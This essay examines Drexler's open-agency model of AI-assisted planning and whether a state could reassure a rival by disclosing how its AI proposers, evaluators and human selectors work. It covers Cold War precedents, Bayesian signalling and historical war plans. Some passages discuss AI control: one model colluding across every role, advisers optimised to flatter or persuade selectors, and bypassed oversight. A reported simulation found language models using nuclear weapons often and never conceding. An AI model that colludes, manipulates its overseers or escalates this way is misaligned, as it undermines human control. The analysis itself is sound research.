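# Showing a rival state how AI-assisted plans are proposed, evaluated and chosen

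## What an open agency is and what a rival would see

An open agency is a way of organising AI work in which separate systems propose, evaluate and carry out plans, and humans choose among the plans. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, introduced the term in 2023. He was concerned with AI safety, and in particular with how people could use very capable systems on large tasks without handing control to any one of them. The same division of work might matter between states. Armed forces have begun to plan with AI, and a rival can count ships and missiles from outside but cannot see which plans the other side drew up, which ones it rejected, or who made the choice. A government that wanted to reassure its rival could show it part of that process.

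The host state shows a rival, the inspecting state, how it proposes, evaluates and chooses AI-assisted plans. The inspecting state must judge what it sees. It wants to learn about intentions, meaning what the host's leaders aim to do, now or later, as distinct from what they are able to do. It also worries that the host could easily draw up a reassuring organisation chart, which may not reflect how it makes decisions.

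### How the model works

An open agency starts with humans giving a goal as a prompt to several generative models, called proposers. The prompt may include a budget, constraints, or a sketch of the kind of plan the humans want. The proposers respond with competing plans, most of which are discarded.

A second group of AI systems, the evaluators, criticises the plans, scores them and rejects some. The remaining plans form the menu. Human selectors compare them with the help of AI systems that explain trade-offs and point out problems, then choose one or ask for revisions. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in steps, each with a limited budget, schedule and scope. Other systems monitor spending, milestones and compliance with the rules, and report to the humans, who revise the plan as results come in.

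Drexler contrasted this with the unitary agent, a single system that has goals, makes plans and acts on them, which had long dominated discussion of AI risk. Such an agent keeps its goals and plans internal, where they may be unreadable and in effect secret, and it may act to overcome opposition. In an open agency, the system that writes a plan has to pass it on, because evaluators, selectors and downstream agents all need to read it, and this is why there is something to show a rival. The contrast is not absolute, because developers can also make a single agent write out its plans, and an organisation with many parts can hold stubbornly to a goal, as many ministries do.

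The model separates roles, but Drexler was explicit that large, general models could fill any or all of them. In *Role Architectures*, a second post from 2023, he added that a single model might help design the structure and then fill every role in it, sometimes with only a different prompt for each. He counts this as an advantage, since another critic needs computing time but no salary. It complicates matters for an inspecting state, because five boxes marked "evaluator" may stand for five systems from different developers or for one system under five sets of instructions. That one system may also have written the plans, which raises the possibility of shared blind spots or collusion.

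### From AI services to agency architectures

Most parts of the open agency model predate its name. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that advanced AI could take the form of many services rather than one mind. In a chapter on strategic decisions, he expected competition to push people towards direct AI control where speed decides the outcome, as in missile guidance or financial trading. Strategy allows more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so senior officials would have little reason to give up their authority. Even under time pressure, they could "scan a menu of presumably excellent options and make a quick, gut choice". Drexler counts this in favour of human control. An inspecting state may find it less reassuring, because an official who picks by instinct from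 a list compiled by machines may have little more than the formal right to decide.

The same report contains an argument about advice that bears on how far such a menu deserves trust. Suppose a plan leads to an outcome of value V if the selectors accept it and W if they do not, and that they accept it with probability p. An adviser that developers have optimised for results will maximise

pV + (1 − p)W.

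Improving the plan raises this sum. When V is greater than W, raising p does too, and exaggeration or flattery can raise p. If developers instead optimise the adviser for V alone, the value of the plan given that the selectors accept it, training no longer rewards persuasion. Drexler concluded that good advice need not be manipulative. He also warned that competition for users could still favour systems whose advice is seductive rather than valuable. Two agencies with the same organisation chart could therefore treat their selectors very differently if their advisers were trained for different objectives, which the chart would not show.

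The 2023 posts named the open agency and listed its roles as proposing, evaluating, selecting, enacting and updating plans, with humans making the choice. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, from January 2025, uses the term "agency architectures" and divides the work into proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing. It doesn't list evaluation separately. Some criticism happens while the proposers compete, and some reaches the humans as advice when they choose. This difference matters because an inspecting state would need to know whether an evaluator can reject plans or only advise on them.

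Drexler gives the pattern another name, "Structured Agency Architecture", in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026. He describes plans as "information artifacts, not commitments", a distinction that matters to anyone who might read a discarded plan as a threat. He also concedes that the pattern leaves some failure modes unaddressed, and he does not supply detailed organisational designs. Without a standard blueprint, inspectors could check a real agency only against the host's description of it.

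### How far practice follows the pattern

Military planners already use tools that cover part of this pattern. Thunderforge, a programme of the US Defense Innovation Unit, has put AI agents into planning and simulation at the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying a report by the trade outlet Breaking Defense, says the agents can build in hours a simulation scenario that used to take specialists weeks. In a test by an outside research organisation, planning teams finished their mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. That figure needs some caution, because the research organisation is unnamed and the same number appears in the title of Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a page on which the tool's vendor promotes an eBook. "Courses of action" are candidate plans in military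 terms, so Thunderforge mainly covers the proposing side of the pattern, though its simulations also help with evaluation.

Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, comes closer to the part of an open agency in which humans choose. Its agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. MeriTalk, a trade news site, reported that the agents would work under human supervision and support both operational planning and targeting. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reported the department's assurance that the network does not select or strike autonomously. As described, this matches Drexler's arrangement, in which machines offer options and a human chooses. But the network is meant to produce options within seconds, a tactical timescale at which he expected control to drift towards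 machines. The agents could also leave only one sensible option on the list without breaking the department's assurance.

Proposed designs go further than the fielded tools. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, gives each specialised agent its own restricted set of tools and data. A human must approve any recommendation that could affect operations or weapons. This is a weaker check than a menu, because the human accepts or rejects a recommendation instead of comparing rival ones. Another design paper, *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), notes that architectures supporting the entire planning cycle set out in military doctrine remain largely unexplored. A complete open agency for a military dispute is still hypothetical, a step or two beyond these systems.

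### Structured transparency

Showing such a system to a rival raises an old problem, because information that reassures can also help an enemy. In his July 2024 essay *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler discussed one answer, structured transparency, which means arrangements that reveal agreed information to another party while protecting the rest. The idea goes back to *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), by Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, including Drexler. They trace many disputes over sharing information to the "copy problem", in which the sender can no longer control how information is used once the recipient has a copy.

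They break the task into five components. Input privacy allows a computation to run on data without exposing the data. Output privacy keeps the recipient from inferring the data from the result. Input verification gives the recipient grounds to believe that the data are genuine, and output verification gives grounds to believe that the agreed computation was run. Flow governance determines who may change the rules. A host state would care most about the two kinds of privacy, while an inspecting state would care more about verification, because it would learn nothing from a perfectly private demonstration on invented files.

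The 2024 essay also describes ways for a host to limit what inspectors learn. The host can redact names and details, limit the number of queries, filter which questions inspectors may ask, delay access until information has lost its tactical value, and withdraw permission if the other side abuses it. It can also let an AI system search raw records inside a secure site and report only agreed kinds of finding. Drexler cites precedents from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of missile sites and production facilities, with limits on their frequency and nature, and exposed the contents of their silos to satellites. Those arrangements covered physical objects, whose presence could be checked, but a satellite cannot show how much weight an admiral gives to an AI system's objection.

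*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's synthesis of the essay series, presents the two ideas together. Agency architectures keep powerful AI steerable, and structured transparency helps rivals verify that nobody is poised to strike. Drexler does not suggest that a state show its rival the agency itself, and nobody else seems to have published such a proposal. The disclosure scheme below is an extrapolation from the two ideas.

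### A maritime dispute and four levels of disclosure

Suppose two states claim the same stretch of sea, which has fishing grounds and a few reefs. Their coastguards regularly encounter each other there. The host state runs an open agency for the dispute. Its proposers generate 200 plans a month, ranging from fisheries offers and patrol schedules to a blockade. Five AI evaluators reduce these to a menu of five, and three officials choose one.

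The AI evaluators cut 200 plans to five, a factor of 40, and the officials then cut five to one, a factor of five. Measured in bits, where one bit is one halving, the evaluators account for about 5.3 of the 7.6 bits that separate 200 plans from one, so they do about 70% of the narrowing before the officials see any plans. This measure is crude because it ignores how much the plans differ. A choice between a blockade and a fisheries deal matters more than any number of choices between patrol timetables. Even so, the measure is reason enough for inspectors to look beyond the three officials who make the final choice.

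The host could open this agency to four depths.

| Level of disclosure | What the inspecting state receives | How the host can protect itself |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation chart | The roles, the rules that link them, and who or what fills each one | Redact names and suppliers |
| Evaluation criteria | The standards for scoring and rejecting plans, such as a ban on any plan that fires first | Withhold thresholds that would expose military limits |
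| Records of plans and verdicts | The 200 plans, the evaluators' scores and objections, the menu and the officials' choice | Delay release, ration queries, or allow only automated searches on a secure site |
| Live access for testing | The chance to submit plans and observe what happens to them | Filter the test plans, cap their number, keep the right to end access |

The host gives up least by showing the first two levels, but they are also the easiest to fake. It could show a chart that nobody follows or genuine criteria that nobody uses. Records are harder to invent. If each evaluator reviews every plan, the agency produces 1,000 verdicts a month, and a forger would have to keep them consistent with each other and with what the host's coastguard then did at sea. The records also reveal much more, since the rejected plans may include the host's best ideas for winning.

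Live access lets inspectors insert a seeded plan, a test plan that the declared criteria should reject, and check whether the evaluators do so. It is the strongest of the four and the one a host would resist longest, because a rival allowed to ask enough questions could work out exactly what the host would tolerate. A government could still cheat by keeping one agency to show visitors and doing its real planning elsewhere.

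*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to sort these levels. It separates the claims made for a system, the evidence about it, and the argument that connects the two. The chart and the criteria are claims, and the records and live tests supply evidence. The inspecting state must then build its own argument that the agency it is shown is the one that governs the host's conduct.

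Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that the weak link was the argument from test results to conclusions about the system, even though their testers had no reason to suspect the system's owner of staging the test. AI agents that retain memory can change from one week to the next without any declared change, and agents may choose their own tools or take on sub-agents after certification. A live test in March is therefore poor evidence about the maritime agency in June. Richard and colleagues add that an operator's presence does not by itself establish human oversight, which applies equally to three officials choosing from a menu of plans.

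However deep its access, the inspecting state must answer two questions. The first is what the agency reveals about the host's intentions. A menu with no blockade on it could mean that the leaders want peace, that the evaluators are cautious, or that a blockade would not have worked that month. The second is whether the roles are real. An evaluator or an official may have formal authority, the right to decide under the rules, and still be decorative, meaning that a different verdict would have led to the same action. Plans may also reach the navy by a bypass, a route that avoids the declared evaluators and selectors. The answer to the second question affects the answer to the first, because a ban on firing first is evidence about the host's leaders only if it constrains the people who give the orders.

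## What the division of roles says about a state's intentions

Suppose the host in the maritime dispute hands over only its organisation chart. The inspecting state then learns just that the host's leaders divide the work among proposers, evaluators and selectors, and that they were willing to tell a rival about it.

Political scientists have long debated the closely related question of whether a state's institutions help outsiders judge its motives. They had parliaments and cabinets in mind, so applying their arguments to an open agency is an extrapolation.

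### Open institutions as evidence

Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist, argued in a 1997 article, "Sheep in Sheep's Clothing", that states which want only security can usually recognise each other, and that democracies are the easiest to recognise because they make policy in the open. Foreign observers can follow the debates, see which factions want what, and notice when a more aggressive faction gains ground. A government that wanted conquest would have to win the argument in public or keep a great many people quiet. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how governments judge their adversaries, lists two further reasons scholars have given. Democratic institutions constrain leaders, and leaders who break public promises face a political penalty at home, known as an audience cost.

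An open agency shares some of these features, since an official who wanted an attack would have to get the plan past the evaluators, and other people would see it in the process. The resemblance is limited because the host draws the chart itself and chooses when to show it, whereas a parliament does not hold its debates for foreign observers.

Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is something a state says or does to convey a message, and a dishonest state can often send it as easily as an honest one. An index is a feature of the state or its conduct that observers believe is tied to what it will actually do. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile published by the American Political Science Association, describes indices as too difficult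 to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is. It adds that Jervis adapted the idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who had studied how people manage the impressions they make in everyday life.

By this standard the chart is a signal, and an easy one to send, since a few officials could draw it in an afternoon. A working agency might be closer to an index if the ministry had relied on it for years and could no longer plan without it.

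How observers interpret even an index depends on their theories. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of social unrest. An analyst who believes that leaders start wars to distract people from trouble at home will treat unrest in a rival state as a sign of coming aggression, while a colleague who doubts the theory will ignore it. Inspectors would disagree about AI evaluators in the same way. Some would assume that the evaluators restrain a navy, and others that they only help it make better war plans.

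### Rosato's objection and the replies

Sebastian Rosato, of the University of Notre Dame, thinks the whole approach fails. In "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers" (winter 2014/15), he argued that great powers cannot confidently judge each other's current intentions from either domestic characteristics or behaviour, and that future intentions are even harder to judge. He later expanded the argument into a book. Irfan's (2023) review, *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, sets out the book's two main claims. The first is that only a few decision-makers have the decisive information, and they have strong reasons to conceal it. The second is that intentions can later change in ways nobody can predict. Rosato counts published strategies, defence reports and even military doctrines as second-hand information, and an organisation chart is second-hand too.

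An open agency weakens the first claim a little, because its written plans put more of the thinking on record. But officials may still not record why they chose one plan over another, and leaders may have a goal that they left out of the prompt.

Charles Glaser, Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen answered Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015), an exchange in the journal *International Security*. Glaser had argued that an arms build-up can change a rival's beliefs about a state's motives, and that verified limits on offensive weapons can reassure it. Kydd had developed a theory of how states earn trust through gestures that involve sacrifice or risk. Haas and Owen had studied how ideology shapes which states leaders see as threats. Rosato replied in the same exchange and kept his position in the 2021 book.

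Rosato tests his theory on the cases that should suit his critics best, in which great powers seem to have stopped competing. These include Russia and Germany under Bismarck, Britain and the United States around 1900, and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. In each case, he found that leaders remained acutely uncertain about the other side. Irfan is persuaded on the whole but raises two difficulties. First, Rosato argues that Britain and the Soviet Union both stopped competing because they lacked the resources. Irfan thinks the cases differ, because Britain was giving up a distant rivalry to deal with nearer ones, while the Soviet Union was giving up its main rivalry and arguably its standing as a great power. Second, intentions belong to individual minds, and it isn't clear how several minds add up to the intention of a state. The maritime agency raises the same problem on a smaller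 scale. If two of its officials want a fisheries deal and the third wants the reefs, the inspecting state can't tell from the chart whose wishes will count.

Much of the disagreement is about how much confidence a state needs. Rosato is right that no institution lets a rival be certain of a state's intentions, and his second claim is hard to answer. But governments act on much less than certainty. An inspecting state that became somewhat more confident about the host could leave a few patrol boats in port without being sure what the host's leaders want. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, takes a similar middle position. He finds that convincing a rival of peaceful aims is systematically harder than convincing it of a willingness to fight, but he rejects the view that reassurance is impossible.

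### How far the evidence should move belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much a piece of evidence is worth. An observer starts with a prior belief, asks how often each kind of state would produce the evidence, and adjusts the belief accordingly. Let the inspecting state begin with a 50% belief that the host is benign, meaning that its leaders have no wish to take anything by force. Suppose that benign states adopt an open agency 80% of the time and aggressive states 60% of the time. After seeing one, the inspecting state should believe that

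P(benign) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 57%.

The chart has moved the rival's belief by seven percentage points. Suppose instead that the structure is binding, so leaders cannot act on a plan that the evaluators or selectors have rejected. Aggressive leaders would find such a structure much less appealing. If only 10% of aggressive states adopt it, the rival's belief rises to 0.40 / 0.45, or about 89%.

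These adoption rates are invented, because there are no open agencies between rivals to count. The important figure is the ratio between the two rates, which is 8 to 1 in the binding case and only 4 to 3 in the other. That ratio depends on how much an aggressive state loses by imitating a benign one. Yoder gives a similar general rule, that a signal becomes more credible as a dishonest sender's net loss from sending it rises, whatever an honest sender loses.

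Refusals carry information too, and the same arithmetic applies to them.

| Benign states that adopt | Aggressive states that adopt | Belief that the host is benign, if it adopts | Belief that the host is benign, if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| 20% | 10% | 67% | 47% |

Unlike the first two rows, the last row allows for the possibility that a binding and visible structure has drawbacks for benign states too. Yoder argues that reassurance usually has this problem, because the gestures scholars most often recommend, such as cutting forces or forgoing expansion, leave even a peaceful state more exposed to third parties or to the rival it is trying to reassure. An open agency would slow the host's decisions and reveal something about how it thinks. If only a fifth of benign states would accept that, the presence of an open agency would still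 be mild evidence that the host is benign, but a refusal would hardly count against the host.

In *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on how to push rivals out of an AI arms race, Drexler argues that a state signals potential hostile intent if it rejects mutual security while understanding that it is feasible. The middle row of the table supports this claim, since a refusal there cuts belief to 18%, but the bottom row does not. A government with ordinary military secrets to protect may well be in the bottom row.

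An inspecting state that has only the chart does not know whether the structure binds. If it thinks the chances are even, it should expect 35% of aggressive states to adopt the structure, the average of 60% and 10%, and its belief should rise to about 70%. Finding out who can overrule an evaluator, and what happens when someone tries, could move that belief toward 89% if the structure binds or toward 57% if it does not.

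### The same chart can serve any goal

It is reasonable to suppose that as many as 60% of aggressive states would adopt an open agency, because the structure is useful to them too. It keeps AI systems steerable equally well whatever the aims of the people steering them. A staff that meant to seize the reefs could use the host's chart unchanged, since it would also want competing plans, harsh critics to find the flaws before the other navy did, and senior officials to make the final choice.

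This objection is close to decisive against a chart on its own. The inspecting state could conclude at most that the host is careful about AI, which is not always reassuring in an adversary. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about its AI, points out that changing the official rules on AI weapons may itself suggest to a rival that new capabilities are coming. A chart showing 200 plans a month could have the same effect.

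The objection is somewhat weaker if the chart includes names and powers. Patell and Guest suggest that a government could appoint people with long records of restraint to decide on the use of force. They rate this as weak on its own, because foreigners may not be able to see how deep the commitment is. Still, an aggressive leader would have a reason not to give a veto to an official who had spent a career opposing military adventures. The number of people involved also matters, for the reason Kydd gave about democracies. A plan to take the reefs is harder to keep secret if it has to pass through a large staff than if only a president and an admiral agree on it.

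Knowing who proposes, evaluates and selects plans, and what powers they have, would not help a rival tell whether the host wants the reefs for fishing or as a first step toward closing a strait. Yoder illustrates this problem with China's push for control in the South China Sea, which could serve at least four purposes: natural resources, regional military power, control over shipping, and national identity. The United States has little stake in some of these and a large stake in others, so the same conduct could point to a limited dispute or a broad one. A state with wide ambitions also has a strong incentive to describe its motives as local, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it presented its demands as the reunification of ethnic Germans.

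The host may not want to look peaceful on every issue. According to Yoder, a state often tries to reassure a rival about its wider aims while trying to look unyielding over a particular asset. Such a state might be glad for its rival to see that hardliners choose among the plans. The rival would be wrong to treat them as proof of general hostility, because the host would be using them to strengthen its bargaining position over that asset.

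### What would make the structure costly to imitate

Patell and Guest sort costly signals into four kinds, following the political scientist Kai Quek. Each kind has an obvious counterpart in an open agency, though Patell and Guest do not discuss open agencies.

*Sunk costs*, such as the money spent on building the agency, are those a state incurs at once, whatever it does later. *Instalment costs*, such as the salaries and delays that come with running the agency, also fall due whatever the state does, but over time. A state *ties its hands* when it arranges to incur a cost only if it breaks its word, for instance by promising in public that its navy will act only on plans from the menu. *Reducible costs* are those a state incurs in advance and recovers by behaving well. Patell and Guest's example is escrow, in which a country might house a large stock of AI chips in a jurisdiction it does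 not control and forfeit them if it attacks.

Patell and Guest show that an expensive agency is no more convincing than a cheap one when the expense is a sunk cost, at least where a state expects AI to give it an overwhelming advantage. In their model, the rival will launch a preventive war unless the host reassures it with a signal. The war would reduce the host's payoff by c, and sending the signal reduces it by m. An aggressive host that escapes the war can later use its advantage to gain V, while a restrained host gains nothing from conquest.

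A restrained host will send the signal only if its cost, m, is less than c, the cost of the war it avoids. An aggressive host avoids the same war and also gains its conquest, worth V, so it will send the signal at any cost up to c + V. If the war would cost 10 and the conquest is worth 30, the restrained host stops sending the signal when m reaches 10, and the aggressive host when m reaches 40. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive host therefore also deters the restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

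Tying hands does better, because a host incurs the penalty only if it breaks its promise. An aggressive host will keep the promise if the penalty is at least V. But then it also has every reason to make the promise, since that averts the war, so the rival sees the same conduct from both kinds of host. The rival is safe but has learned nothing about the host's intentions. In Patell and Guest's model, the two kinds of host behave differently only if we also assume that an aggressive state would rather fight now than hold an advantage it can't use.

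This complicates the figure of 89%, which depends on the assumption that nine in ten aggressive states would turn down a binding structure. They would do so only if they could bear the consequences of refusing. If refusal meant war, many of them would accept, and the inspecting state's belief would fall back towards 50% even as the danger fell. A rival that cares more about what the host will do than about what the host's leaders would like to do may be content with that.

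It is doubtful that any penalty could be large enough. Yoder notes that publics tend to punish leaders more for weakness than for toughness, so voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary. In some of the experiments he cites, audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, and in others no audience costs for assurances appeared. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment with more favourable results, but they too doubt that American voters would object if breaking a promise seemed to benefit the country. Their closest proposal to an open agency is a set of written rules on how government may use AI, with audits and a public process for changing them. They expect the rules to tie a government's hands slightly, because getting round them would take some effort.

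### Why AI makes signalling harder

Patell and Guest identify two problems that AI makes worse. The first is the *power-shift problem*, in which a state's present conduct is a poor guide to what it would do with far more power. While other states can still hurt the host, it has good reason to behave well whatever its aims. Penalties that look heavy today may seem trivial to the host once AI has multiplied its economy. An aggressive host could let its evaluators reject blockades for as long as a blockade would fail, then dismiss the evaluators when one would work.

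Yoder finds the same pattern among rising powers in general. In the early 2000s China cooperated with institutions led by the United States. Some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have cooperated too, to avoid containment and keep growing. The United States could not tell whether China was hostile, so it hedged.

Hedging can make signals more informative. Yoder describes a policy of limited containment that a declining state maintains no matter how its rival behaves. A hostile state then gains less by pretending to be benign, since it will meet some opposition anyway, and is more likely to reveal its hostility. In the maritime dispute, the inspecting state could announce that it would keep a certain number of patrols whatever the host disclosed. However, a benign host would then get less in return for disclosing information.

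Patell and Guest call the other difficulty the *type-shift problem*. A state's "type" is signalling theorists' word for what its leaders want, and most of their models assume that it stays fixed. In practice leaders leave office, and those who stay may find that their aims grow with their power. Patell and Guest work out how much of this a rival can tolerate. Let p be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gains its advantage, and let L be the rival's loss if that happens. The rival will hold back from preventive war only if

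p ≤ c / L,

where c is again the cost of the war, this time to the rival. If war would cost 10 and subjugation 100, the rival can accept a risk of at most 10%. On those figures even the binding structure would not be enough, because a belief of 89% leaves an 11% chance that the host was aggressive all along.

The evidence also becomes less informative over time. Suppose the inspecting state is 89% confident that its rival's leaders are benign. It also thinks that each year there is a 5% chance that aggressive leaders will replace benign ones, and no chance of the reverse. Its confidence falls to about 69% after five years and 53% after ten, close to where it began.

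These thresholds come from the most demanding case, in which the rival is sure that the host will gain a decisive advantage and fears for its own survival. Patell and Guest stress that real governments would be unsure about both, so much weaker reassurance might be enough. Two states disputing some reefs are even further from this case. Either would probably lose more in a war than the reefs are worth, and the decisions that depend on the host's intentions are smaller, such as how many ships to send and whether to sign a fishing agreement.

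An open agency might help somewhat when leadership changes. New leaders inherit its rules and staff, and if they have to amend the rules openly, the rival gets some warning. The chart would then be more useful to the rival if it checked it every few months instead of filing it away. Patell and Guest similarly argue that diplomacy has to be continuous because each exchange provides fresh evidence that aims have not changed.

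### What governments have relied on

Bayes' rule describes how an inspecting state should reason. Yarhi-Milo studied how governments have actually reasoned, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviews with former officials. Her three cases were British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's views of the Soviet Union, and the second Reagan administration's views of the Soviet Union as the Cold War ended.

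She compared three explanations of how observers judge an adversary's intentions. They might look at its military capabilities, or at costly actions such as invading a neighbour or signing an arms treaty. The third explanation, which she calls selective attention, is that different observers attend to different things, with leaders drawn to vivid personal impressions and intelligence services to whatever they are practised at measuring. For each case she checked whether assessments changed when the supposed indicator changed, and whether the documents gave that indicator as a reason. Selective attention fitted the evidence best.

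Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, is the starkest example. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote privately that this was "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some of his Cabinet thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Chamberlain gave up his view only when Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia the following March, a costly act that also humiliated him personally. Ronald Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev were critical in changing his view of Soviet aims, and they helped him interpret Gorbachev's concessions. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, still believed the Soviet Union was expansionist despite those concessions.

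A sceptical starting point alone cannot explain Weinberger's case. An observer who initially saw a 10% chance that a state was benign, and who accepted the adoption rates for a binding structure, would raise that estimate to 47% on seeing the state adopt one. To stay at 10%, he would have to believe that aggressive states adopt the structure just as readily as benign ones. Yarhi-Milo found that hawks reasoned in much this way, treating reassuring acts as deception or as the product of economic need.

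The intelligence services mostly counted weapons. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they judged its intentions largely by such estimates of readiness. American estimates of the Soviet Union were sometimes circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future forces and then inferred intentions from the projections. Stansfield Turner, President Carter's director of intelligence, recalled that he had to allow that Carter, who had met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, might understand him better than the analysts did.

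Yarhi-Milo did not ask whether these observers were right. All three of her cases involve democracies judging non-democratic states, because the other side's archives were too thin to study. A one-party state might weigh the evidence differently. Her findings nonetheless suggest that an organisation chart would get little attention in the inspecting state. It is too abstract to impress a head of government, and it is not something military intelligence is used to counting. Leaders would probably learn more, or feel that they had, from an afternoon with the three officials who choose the plans, but a host that wanted to deceive them could easily arrange such a meeting. Intelligence analysts would look at the size of the host's fleet and data centres. The inspecting state would need other people, trained to judge procedures, to work out whether the evaluators and officials on the chart could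 stop a plan.

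## What plans, criteria and rejections add

The host would next open its evaluation criteria and its monthly records of plans and verdicts. Readers in the inspecting state would probably turn first to the blockade plan because it would be the most alarming document in the file, but it would be weak evidence of what the host's leaders intend.

### Plans for wars that nobody wants

Armed forces prepare for wars that their governments hope to avoid, partly as insurance and partly for practice. In May 1930 the American secretaries of war and the navy approved War Plan Red, a plan for war with the British Empire. History News Network's *Behind Its Warm Front, the United States Made Cold Calculations*, a reprint of a 2005 newspaper article, describes the 94-page plan, in which a joint force captures the port of Halifax to cut Canada off from Britain and then seizes power plants near Niagara Falls.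 The planners meant to keep the territory. But mid-level officers wrote such plans largely as exercises in logistics, and neither the president nor Congress ever considered this one. In 1921 a Canadian officer had drawn up a plan to send troops into Seattle, Minneapolis and Albany at the first evidence of an American invasion. Andrew McNaughton, who later led the Canadian army, cancelled it in 1928.

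War Plan Red stayed secret until 1974, but Canadians read some related testimony in 1935, after the Government Printing Office released it by mistake that April. A committee of the House of Representatives had heard the testimony in February, in closed hearings on new air bases, including one near the Great Lakes. Galen Roger Perras describes the episode in Donaghy and Carroll's *In the National Interest*, a collection on Canadian foreign policy. General F. M. Andrews doubted that Canada would join a coalition against the United States, but said that if it did, bombers from the new base could strike Toronto and Montreal. *Dramatic Move by President*, a press report from that May, says General C. E. Kilbourne thought it might be necessary to seize British and French islands in the Atlantic. It also says the bill disguised the Great Lakes base as an intermediate station for transcontinental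 flights.

President Roosevelt disowned the officers' statements within days. In his *Letters Regarding the Perpetuation Peace and Friendship with Canada* (1935), he told the committee's chairman that they did not reflect the government's purposes or motives, and that none of its "plans or policies" envisaged changing its friendly relations with any country. He was probably right about the motives but wrong about the plans, because the War Department was revising War Plan Red at about that time, though he may not have known it. George Dern, the secretary of war, assured him that the officers had given only personal opinions. Perras disagrees, and lists five official documents from the period that had identified possible air threats from Canada.

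Readers abroad drew different conclusions. The Spectator's *America's Unguarded Frontier* (1935) judged that Roosevelt's disclaimer had softened the effect of the testimony, and noted that the officers' real worry was Japan. McNaughton, who had cancelled Canada's own plan to occupy American cities, warned Prime Minister R. B. Bennett that the testimony foreshadowed an American protectorate. Bennett was largely unmoved and gave him a handful of aircraft. O. D. Skelton, the senior official in Canada's foreign ministry, was amused at first and later suspicious. The diplomat Hume Wrong ridiculed Roosevelt's denial, asking why the United States had a military if it had no such plans.

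Wrong rightly argued that a blanket denial of hostile plans is hard to believe and that one leaked document can discredit it. A host that admitted to planning blockades and showed what happened to those plans would be easier to believe.

A plan is stronger evidence if a leader asked for it. On 4 December 1941 the *Chicago Tribune* revealed Rainbow Five, a plan for war with Germany that called for an American army of ten million. According to American Heritage's *The Big Leak* (2025), the White House press secretary replied that the army and navy customarily made plans for all possible emergencies. That would have been a fair description of War Plan Red, but it was a poor defence of Rainbow Five, because the newspaper had also printed Roosevelt's letter ordering the plan. Even so, the plan did not show that the major who wrote it, Albert Wedemeyer, wanted the war it described, let alone that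 the country did. He opposed Roosevelt's policy and thought it was leading the country into a premature war.

A week later Germany declared war on the United States. In the speech transcribed by the BBC as *Hitler Announcement to the Reichstag Concerning the Declaration of War* (1941), Hitler cited the plan to attack Germany by 1943 and said that nobody had officially denied it. American Heritage gives the leak a large part in his decision. But he mentioned the plan only near the end of a long list of grievances, and Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor four days earlier, so the leak may have been more of a pretext than a cause, though either way a hostile reader could use the document.

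### Proposals from machines

An open agency would produce hostile plans even if everyone in it wanted peace. In a footnote to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler proposes that AI red teams, systems that play the attacker, search for military strategies for "achieving destruction and power". Competing systems would search for ways to thwart those strategies, and all of this would happen inside sealed simulations. A host that followed this advice would have a large archive of attack plans, some of them brilliant, that it had commissioned for defence. If peaceful and aggressive states would both hold such an archive, finding one should not change a rival's beliefs about the host's intentions.

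AI also removes a clue to how seriously a state takes a plan. When officers spent months on one, somebody had thought it worth their time. Air University's *Air Force Experiments with AI Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that in a 2025 US Air Force experiment, two vendors' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Wright-Patterson AFB's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* describes a later experiment in which AI systems drew up courses of action in under a minute and the best of them were 97% viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable. These were tactical problems, and a plan for a long maritime dispute would take more work. But if AI can produce a detailed, workable blockade plan in a minute, the plan's quality doesn't show that anyone cares about it.

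The plans may reflect the model more than the state. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. In more than 300 turns, no model chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Developers have since replaced these models, and Payne asked them to act as leaders rather than to write plans for someone else. Still, a host that used similar systems as proposers might find no concessions among its 200 plans, even if its officials would have welcomed one.

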